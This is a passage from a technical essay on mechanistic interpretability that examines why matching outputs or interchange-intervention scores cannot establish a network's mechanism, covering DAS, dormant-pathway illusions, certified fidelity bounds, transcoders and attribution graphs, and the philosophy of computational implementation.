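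A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. Some models contain heads that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. If the rule works on every test input, scrubbing those heads only improves performance, which can hide gaps in an incomplete hypothesis. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. To expose important omissions, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis in whatever way most changes the scrubbed result.

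### Several algorithms with perfect scores

In the XOR example, a single exchange distinguished two readings of a node. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested how often interchange interventions rule out all but one reading, using the same small networks it had used to count circuits. The researchers searched the possible sets of neurons for each variable of a candidate algorithm and called a mapping perfect if its IIA was 1. To avoid counting near-duplicates, they kept only the perfect mappings that were not contained in a broader perfect mapping, and called these minimal.

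Testing just two candidate algorithms against the XOR network that had 85 perfect circuits yielded 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

That count is unusually high, since the networks in one of the study's later comparisons had just under ten perfect minimal mappings each, spread over two or three algorithms. But the trained networks usually had more than one. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid mapping. Adding noise to the training inputs made no significant difference.

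A second XOR network, for which the paper lists every result, shows what the ties consist of. The researchers tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four of them had perfect mappings, twelve in all:

| Formula | Perfect minimal mappings |
|---|---|
| NOT (x AND y) AND (x OR y) | 2 |
| NOT ((x AND y) OR NOT (x OR y)) | 2 |
| The second formula, AND (x OR y) | 4 |
| NOT (((x AND y) OR NOT (x OR y)) OR NOT (x OR y)) | 4 |

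All four are variants of Algorithm 1. The first two differ only in whether they negate the intermediate values, and the other two add a redundant step. Algorithm 2 isn't among them. In this network, the exchanges narrowed down the basic strategy but not how to write it or where it happens. For example, x OR y could be in either of two first-layer neurons. The total number of perfect mappings therefore overstates the disagreement about the algorithm, but anyone editing the network would still need to know which neuron to change.

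### Alignment maps that fit untrained networks

Those searches matched each variable to whole neurons. DAS can also use combinations of neurons, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function at all. They prove that, under five assumptions, *every* algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of *every* network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
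- Every layer has a different state for each input, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The XOR network illustrates why this is possible. Suppose a hidden layer has a different state for each of the four inputs, and a researcher wants to show that it represents P. The alignment map can translate each state into two coordinates, one for the value of P and one that labels the input. The exchange described earlier combines P = 1, from (1,0), with the label for (1,1). No ordinary run produces that combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused state. The researcher chooses one from which the later layers output 1, as Algorithm 2 predicts. The same method works for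 U, or for any other variable, because the map can store the right response to every exchange.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps different inputs distinct, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a model's last layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

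Experiments show that training can sometimes find such maps. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the IOI task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second name in the sentence, and the algorithm outputs the other name. With a nonlinear alignment map, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves its task.

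In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, the score depended heavily on how complex the map was:

| Alignment map | IIA in the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Near-perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
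| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |

A finding that holds with linear maps can also disappear with more flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a small network that receives two pairs of vectors and returns "true" when the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, of three candidate algorithms, the two that compute an equality as an intermediate step fitted the early layers much better than the third, which suggested where the network computes that equality. With nonlinear maps, they fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% in an untrained version of the network.

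A third algorithm, which only stores the first vector, stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every type of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, since the vector does seem to be present in the activations. In the IOI experiment, the maps worked on new prompts but failed when the test prompts contained names absent from training. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones too, so testing with new names can expose a map that has only memorised responses.

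Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. There is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, so a linear map may miss a variable that the network represents, but an unrestricted map can find one that it doesn't. They know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think that the relevant features are linear. Whatever the map, it seems useful to compare its IIA with the IIA on the same network before training, and with its IIA on kinds of input that the map was not trained on. If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one, the result is weak evidence about what the network learned.

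### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even a linear map can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that patching a direction in activation space can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the patch succeeds only by activating a hidden, "dormant" pathway. Their criticism included distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the directions that make patches succeed.

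A network with three activations shows how this could happen. The input x is 1 or −1, and

- h₁ = x, but no later part of the network reads it;
- h₂ = 0 on every input, though the output would respond to it;
- h₃ = x, which produces the behaviour;
- the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x in ordinary runs.

Suppose a researcher looks for x in the layer that contains h₁ and h₂, while h₃ bypasses that layer, and patches the diagonal direction, in which h₁ and h₂ increase together. With x = −1 as the base and x = 1 as the source, the base state (h₁, h₂) is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). Replacing the base's value along the diagonal with the source's moves the base state to (0, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, as it would if the layer represented x. The patch also works with the base and source swapped, so the IIA is 1. Yet the layer contributes nothing to the output in any ordinary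 run. The patch turns a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, into a change in h₂, which affects the output but normally stays at 0.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had worked on DAS, replied in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, one of their arguments is that DAS explanations are still useful in practice, because they predict what the patches will do and let people control the model. In the example, patching the diagonal reliably changes the output from −1 to 1, whether or not the unpatched network uses that direction.

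*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the dispute resolved once each side states the goal of its explanations. That is right about control, but the practical defence is limited even by its own standard, because the explanation predicts the results of one kind of patch but not another. A researcher who believed that the layer represents x would expect the output to change if the layer were frozen at its average, but in this network freezing it has no effect.

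One way to check for the illusion is to patch each part of the direction separately. In the small network, patching h₁ alone doesn't change the output because no later component uses h₁, and patching h₂ alone doesn't change the output because h₂ is 0 in both runs. If the layer did supply x to the output, the part of the direction that later components use would differ between the runs, and patching that part alone would change the output. The parts are much harder to separate in a language model, because a direction can affect the output through many nonlinear components. The experiments with planted pathways, described earlier, found that existing checks miss many such cases.

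### What a finite sample of interventions supports

In a large model, researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible exchanges, so a reported IIA is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a method for attaching a guarantee to it. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the network and the algorithm agree. The quantity of interest, θ, is the average score over both distributions. If the researcher draws n tests at random and their average is θ̂, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

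|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.95 would support the claim that the true value is above 0.90. A margin of 0.01 would require 18,445 tests.

This formula assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. But people often check results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes them more likely to report a lucky streak. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. The researcher can then stop at any time, but the margin at 1,000 tests grows to 0.095. A more refined version adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

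The method also lets a researcher concentrate on exchanges that seem likely to fail. The researcher then weights each test by its probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the distribution used to choose the tests. The weights correct for the unusually difficult set of tests, so the average still estimates θ.

The guarantee applies to a single hypothesis chosen in advance. A researcher who tries 20 alignment maps and reports the best one has to correct for the selection, for instance by using δ/20 for each. Likewise, someone who trains a map with DAS has to compute the interval on pairs not used in training.

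The result also depends on the declared interventions. Asiaee tested compressed versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, exchanging each retained unit's value between two images with probability p. The versions in the table reduced the hidden layer from 512 units to 256.

| How the 256 units were obtained | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Tests needed to certify at least 0.90 at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
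|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

All three versions, including the one that kept units at random, qualify for a certificate of at least 0.90 fidelity when the exchanges are mild, but none does when they are more severe. A certificate that omits p could therefore be very misleading.

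The three certificates do not conflict, because each covers one simplified network and doesn't rule out that another might do equally well. Similarly, Asiaee tested five circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ranging from 3 to 13 attention heads, by measuring how much of the clean behaviour returned when a circuit's activations were restored. Asiaee certified an average recovery of at least 0.95 for each circuit. A narrow interval around 0.97 shows that the estimate is precise, but it doesn't show which of the five sets of heads is the mechanism.

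Researchers can compare two explanations by scoring both on the same tests and computing an interval for the difference in scores. For severe exchanges, Asiaee estimated that merging units produced 0.033 less disagreement with the original network than keeping units at random. This difference was smaller than the simpler interval's margin of 0.067 but larger than the refined interval's margin of 0.016, so only the refined interval ruled out a tie.

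Asiaee describes the method as a solution to estimation, which leaves open whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure. In the small XOR networks, two binary inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, so a researcher can test every pair and eliminate sampling error. Even then, the twelve perfect mappings in the fully listed network would all have an IIA of exactly 1, so IIA could not distinguish between them.

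## Replacement models that match outputs but compute differently

The explanations so far refer to parts of the network itself. Some researchers instead train more readable components to imitate parts of the network, trace a behaviour through this substitute, and attribute what they find to the original. The substitute may match the original's outputs using a calculation that the original never performs.

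### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input x and computes

a = φ(W_enc x), ŷ = W_dec a,

where a lists the activations of the transcoder's features, φ sets low values to zero, and ŷ is its estimate of the layer's true output y. Training reduces the squared error ‖ŷ − y‖² and adds a penalty for active features, so only a few are active at a time. The attraction is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, while a sparse feature is more likely to respond to one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study the year-completion task Greater-Than.

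*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

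The researchers build a local replacement model to study one prompt more closely. They add back the exact difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the outputs match the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the error terms are specific to one input, so the match is guaranteed only for that prompt.

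An attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature receives a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from s to t has the value

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight connecting it to t. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 therefore contributes 1. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

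For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general, and the other runs from "Michael Jordan" through features related to basketball. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

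### The right outputs from a different calculation

Training a transcoder rewards it for accurate outputs and few active features, and neither goal requires it to work as the MLP does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how the two can come apart. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

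y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

In the original network, each output depends only on the corresponding input. On randomly generated data, in which each number is either 0 or between −1 and 1, the transcoder recovers this solution almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the transcoder's training data, at a rate of 5% in the main example. The transcoder developed a "datapoint feature" that detects p and outputs p, a mechanism the original network does not have.

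The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because the original solution needs three active features on p, one for each 1, while the datapoint feature handles all three 1s by itself. Olah found that the effect's strength depended on the product of the repetition rate and the sparsity penalty, so the shortcut requires both repetition and a penalty.

As a simplified example of what goes wrong, suppose a datapoint feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to each of the first three outputs, and that no other feature is active near p.

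| First three inputs | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |

The transcoder is exactly right on p, but changing one input there changes all three of its outputs.

The example also shows why a transcoder has no ready-made rule for translating interventions. When a circuit is a subgraph, a researcher can start by making the same edit to the same node in the circuit and the original model. Here, switching off the original neuron for x₁ on input p changes the output to (0, 1, 1). No edit to the datapoint feature can produce this output, because the feature always writes the same value to all three outputs. To switch off the feature in the original model, a researcher can subtract its contribution from the original layer's output, but that edit corresponds to switching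 off three neurons together. For a cross-layer feature, the researcher must also choose which layers to subtract it from.

Studies still use output agreement to defend conclusions about mechanisms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared models of four sizes and found no "extractive" circuits in the smallest. The replacement model matched that model's top token 98.7% of the time, which the study takes as "ruling out decomposition quality as an explanation" for the missing circuits. This agreement makes it unlikely that the transcoders failed to reproduce the model's answers, but they may have reached those answers through different features. The graph could then be missing a circuit that the model has.

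A single score can also overstate how closely a replacement model's outputs match the original's. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders and compared the images the two versions produced from the same prompts. The replacement preserved the composition and the placement of objects, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

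Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of slopes that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the original network's Jacobian is

1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

because each output follows only its own input. The simplified datapoint feature has a 1 in all nine positions. A penalty on the squared difference between the two tables would therefore detect the shortcut even though the outputs agree. Computing the full table is expensive, so Olah multiplies each Jacobian by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

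In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might still match the Jacobian without computing the same way, by using barely active features with steep slopes. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, its Jacobian will include small side effects that a clean explanation should omit. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and its claims as low-confidence.

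Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in trained language models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two Jacobians have the same pattern of slopes and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from "neuron features", whose input and output directions closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These features alone scored about 0.3, and all the others together scored about 0.05.

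The low total is hard to interpret because any sparse description omits some of the layer's small effects. In late layers, a small selection of the MLP's own neurons matched or exceeded the transcoder's score without any training. The contrast between the neuron group and the transcoder's other features is more informative, because it suggests that most of those other features capture little of how the layer responds to small changes.

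Retraining gave similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and looked for features with a close match in the other run. Making the transcoders larger added many features, but comparatively few that recurred across runs. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, including 7,600 neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, including 10,500 neuron features.

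The unstable features may still be easy to label. When the researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, they found one that fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But a feature can mark a phrase in the text without corresponding to a step in the MLP's calculation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the original model represents such features. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes, so it does not show what happens when a feature is switched off.

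### Shortcuts across layers

Olah argues that an ordinary transcoder can't diverge much from the original model's computation, because it must reproduce each layer's output using only one nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms that had to produce the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder must also reproduce every layer's output, but a feature from an early layer can directly supply the output of a later one.

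*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that produced the same behaviour.

Suppose a network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. A cross-layer transcoder can give each of the 16 possible inputs its own first-layer feature, which writes the two XOR values for that input into the first layer's output and the final answer into the second layer's output. All of the transcoder's outputs are correct, but its graph has no path from the XORs to the answer. If a researcher sets a XOR b to 0 in the original network, the answer becomes 0, whereas the graph predicts no change.

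The usual sparsity penalty encourages this difference in computation, because using an early feature twice can incur a smaller penalty than representing the intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues' version depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, their combined length is √2, or about 1.41, while two features that each write one such vector have a total length of 2.

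Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case of this in a language model. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another. The graph from cross-layer transcoders moved the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the chain disappeared. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's mechanism.

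Another check is to compare scores across different ways of running the substitute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three: replacing one MLP at a time; replacing them all but giving each transcoder the original model's activations; and replacing them all and letting errors from earlier layers carry forward. A substitute that exactly replicated every MLP would score about the same in all three. A large gap is therefore evidence against exact replication, but equal scores don't prove that the substitute shares the model's mechanism. For example, the absolute-value transcoder would pass this check if p were the only test input.

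### Matches that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Simplified models had raised a similar concern before circuit tracing. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, rather than training a separate substitute. They either kept only the directions in which these vectors vary most or replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

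The simplified model, with only four directions left, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

A simplified model could also be more accurate than the original. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on new bracket patterns. But on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right, so matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input did not guarantee matching it on another.

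Friedman and colleagues suggest that their data-based simplifications kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that mattered mainly on harder inputs. They saw a similar gap in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head that seemed to copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for other programming languages. However, they found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar inputs do not always expose a difference.

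The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. The results show that fitting the training data closely does not rule out the same kind of failure in transcoders, but they do not show how often it happens. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might compute a different function on other inputs. They hope that varied training data and the requirement to match every layer reduce the risk.

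### Perturbing features in the original model

Because the graph describes the substitute, Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions in the original model:

1. They choose a group of related features and a range of layers.
2. They change the group's activations, often to the negative of their normal values, and calculate the MLP outputs that result.
3. They write those outputs into the original model and hold them fixed throughout the chosen range.
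4. They run the remaining layers, with attention patterns fixed, and measure the changes in later features and in the output.

In the Michael Jordan example, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly affected the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. This supports the graph, in which the two paths run in parallel.

Tests of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 gave more mixed results. According to the graph, one pathway works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself. The tests support the existence of a separate pathway for the last digit more strongly than any exact account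 of what it does after an edit.

The researchers also measured agreement more broadly in the 18-layer model:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| A feature's influence on later features in the graph, and the effect of ablating it in the original model | Rank correlation of 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts |
| The changes caused by the same perturbation in the local replacement model and the original, one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8; normalised squared error of about 0.4 |
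| The same changes many layers later | Much worse agreement, especially in size |

A rank correlation of 0.72 means the graph orders effects from weak to strong fairly well. It does not measure whether the graph gets their direction right, because the researchers ignored the signs. The second comparison is more demanding because it covers the whole pattern of changes. The decline in agreement over several layers matters because most explanations of a model's answer involve chains of features.

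Some confirmations are also nearly automatic. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the output. With attention fixed, the same linear weights determine both the edge from A to B and how a perturbation of A reaches B, so suppressing A will almost always lower B. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard only the later effects, on C and the output, as a real test.

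Their published tests were lenient in other ways. They usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects had the expected direction, and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features well past zero to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as "very coarse" and say the graphs' predictions are far more detailed than it can check.

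A successful perturbation therefore supports the graph at the features the researchers changed, for the prompt and edit they used. Even after pruning, a graph may have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, most of which no experiment has tested individually. The average correlation gives some reason to expect other strong connections to hold, but researchers can't use it to identify the ones that don't.

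These perturbations also cannot reveal a mechanism that operates through changes in attention, because they keep attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not explain why the model attended to that word, which probably depends on the earlier "Aunt". Suppressing the "Sally" features could confirm the connection without explaining the attention.

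## What a claim about mechanism requires

A circuit or a replacement model can match a network's outputs while computing them in a different way. These cases suggest a general argument against relying on outputs alone:

1. To say that a network works by certain steps is to say, among other things, what would happen if someone altered those steps.
2. Agreement in outputs shows only what happens when nobody alters them.
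3. So agreement in outputs cannot establish the steps.

For example, suppose we add a third network to the OR and AND networks. A and B again copy X, but the output is A, and nothing uses B.

| | OR network | AND network | A-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | X | X | X |
| do(B=0) | X | 0 | X |
| do(A=0) | X | 0 | 0 |
| do(B=1) | 1 | X | X |

On ordinary runs, the three networks have the same output and the same value at every node. Someone who recorded all this activity without seeing the wiring could not tell which network produced it. The argument therefore applies to recordings of internal activity as well as to outputs.

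### When a physical system carries out a computation

The first premise has support from an older philosophical debate about when a physical system implements a computation. On a simple account, it does so if we can label its physical states so that they follow the same sequence as the computation's states. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this account makes implementation trivial. He considered finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them, and claimed that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every one of them.

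Suppose an automaton alternates between ON and OFF, and a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If ON means "10 or 12 degrees" and OFF means "11 or 13 degrees", the rock goes through ON, OFF, ON, OFF, just as the automaton does. Other labels would match any other sequence of four states. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be what makes something a mind, since rocks would perform the same computations.

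Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a physical system implements an automaton only if it would follow the automaton's rules for every state and input, including those that never occur. If the automaton has a reset button that always returns it to ON, the system must have something that would have the same effect, even if it is never used. Putnam's labels describe only one run of the rock, so they don't meet this requirement. Chalmers also proposed automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system.

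In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running one program on one input. He took this to show that nobody can explain conscious experience in terms of function. The result does not help explain how a network works, because a trace records only what happened in a run, and the three gate networks have identical traces.

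*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to make Chalmers's requirement precise. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if a researcher can reversibly recode the system's variables and then group them so that the groups respond to edits as the algorithm's variables do. The algorithm then matches what the system would do under edits as well as what it actually does.

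The account does not specify which recodings to allow. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a system receives two pairs of symbols and outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes S₁, whether the first pair matches, and S₂, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether S₁ and S₂ are equal. A different circuit computes T₁, whether the first pair matches, but computes the final answer, T₂, directly from all four symbols. It then outputs T₂.

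In this second circuit, T₁ has no effect on the output. But S₂ is 1 exactly when T₁ and T₂ are equal, so we can translate T₁ and T₂ into S₁ and S₂ and back without losing information. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm. The edits are odd, though, because to imitate setting S₁ to 1, a researcher must hold T₁ at 1 and also rewrite the rule for T₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

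Many people would say that this circuit does not really compare the pairs separately. But if researchers allow every reversible recoding, implementation becomes nearly as trivial as it was for Putnam's rock, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows for networks that solve their task. Geiger and colleagues accept this result but keep the permissive definition, because even a strange recoding gives a researcher control over the system in principle. They deny, however, that every true claim of implementation explains much. Getting the hypothetical cases right may therefore not be enough to show that a network works by certain steps, but the argument against output evidence requires only that getting them right is necessary.

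### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the model's "ur-explanation", their term for an ideal account that explains the model's behaviour by its learned internal structure.

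Under their formal definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over some data if the activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's on those data. Taken literally, this definition is too weak. The claim that the output is A AND B gives the right value for every node of the OR network on both inputs, so it would count as perfectly faithful, even though setting B to 0 would show that it is wrong.

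Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe explanatory faithfulness as matching the model's causal structure at every stage. This causal version rules out the AND explanation, and it is the one that supports claims about steps. Testing it requires the kind of edits used to test interventional faithfulness.

The same issue arises when a researcher claims that some activations represent a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Recordings can show that the information is present, but researchers need edits to show that the model uses it. In the circuit for comparing pairs, T₁ carries perfect information about the first pair, but the circuit never uses it.

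### Objections to the argument

A pragmatist would object that an explanation does not have to describe the steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* outlines a view on which people can judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict, control or make decisions, regardless of how close it is to the truth. An engineer who only wants to forecast a model's answers to routine requests can use any circuit that gives the same answers.

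This is a good defence of the engineer, but it does not refute the first premise, which is about people who claim that the network works by particular steps. The engineer no longer makes that claim. A pragmatist who wants control also needs to know what happens after an edit. The circuit {A} predicts every output of the OR network, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to remove the behaviour by setting A to 0.

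Usefulness can also be misleading if nobody compares it with a suitable baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this warning even though it takes a pragmatic view of explanation. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

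The paper reports a related problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable, in any layer, from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Such a probe may be useful for sorting reviews, but its accuracy is not good evidence of anything BERT learned.

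Another objection is that the second premise, as stated, is false of the ablation-based scores researchers usually use to test circuits, because these scores come from editing the network. If the path through A still produces the unedited output when B is held at 0, the researcher has learned how the network responds to do(B=0), and this alone rules out the AND network.

Agreement after an edit shows only how the network responds to that edit. For example, the OR network and the A-only network both output X under do(B=0), but differ under do(A=0) and do(B=1). We therefore cannot tell from a perfect ablation score with B set to 0 whether B is a second route to the output or has no influence on it.

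Even when outputs cannot establish a claim about a network, they can make it more likely. If a network answers correctly on a vast range of inputs that were not in its training data, it probably has not just memorised a list of answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this by applying the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to networks. The argument is that it would be a miracle if a theory that was far from the truth kept making accurate new predictions. In the same way, they argue, a network's success on new inputs is a reason to think that its internal structure corresponds to something in the world. This supports the claim that there is a structure to find, but it does not identify the steps the network follows. For example, both algorithms for XOR give the right answer on every input, so correct answers cannot show which one a network uses.

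Interventional and counterfactual tests can still leave more than one explanation standing. In one of the small XOR networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 159 mappings had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each of the two algorithms tested. Researchers nevertheless have reason to test their claims with edits for which rival explanations predict different results.

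### Does one explanation have to be right?

People tend to expect a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* links this expectation to a preference for unified stories and definite conclusions. That preference is not evidence that networks have unique explanations. Realists, pluralists and people who would choose between explanations by their simplicity disagree about whether they do.

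Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that the aim of interpretability is to find it. One point in favour of this view is that a network is a definite object. The OR network differs from the AND network regardless of how anyone wants to use them, and a researcher who cannot tell them apart is missing a fact about the networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the no-miracles argument to explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations in every layer, and edits confirm that these activations are representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the truth. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique and that researchers can have reason to believe they have approximately found it.

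The argument supports approximate truth more than uniqueness. In the OR network, {A} and {B} each predict every output because the path through each is sufficient, not by coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that statistical tests of circuits, such as those of Shi and colleagues, could provide evidence of explanatory faithfulness, but concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

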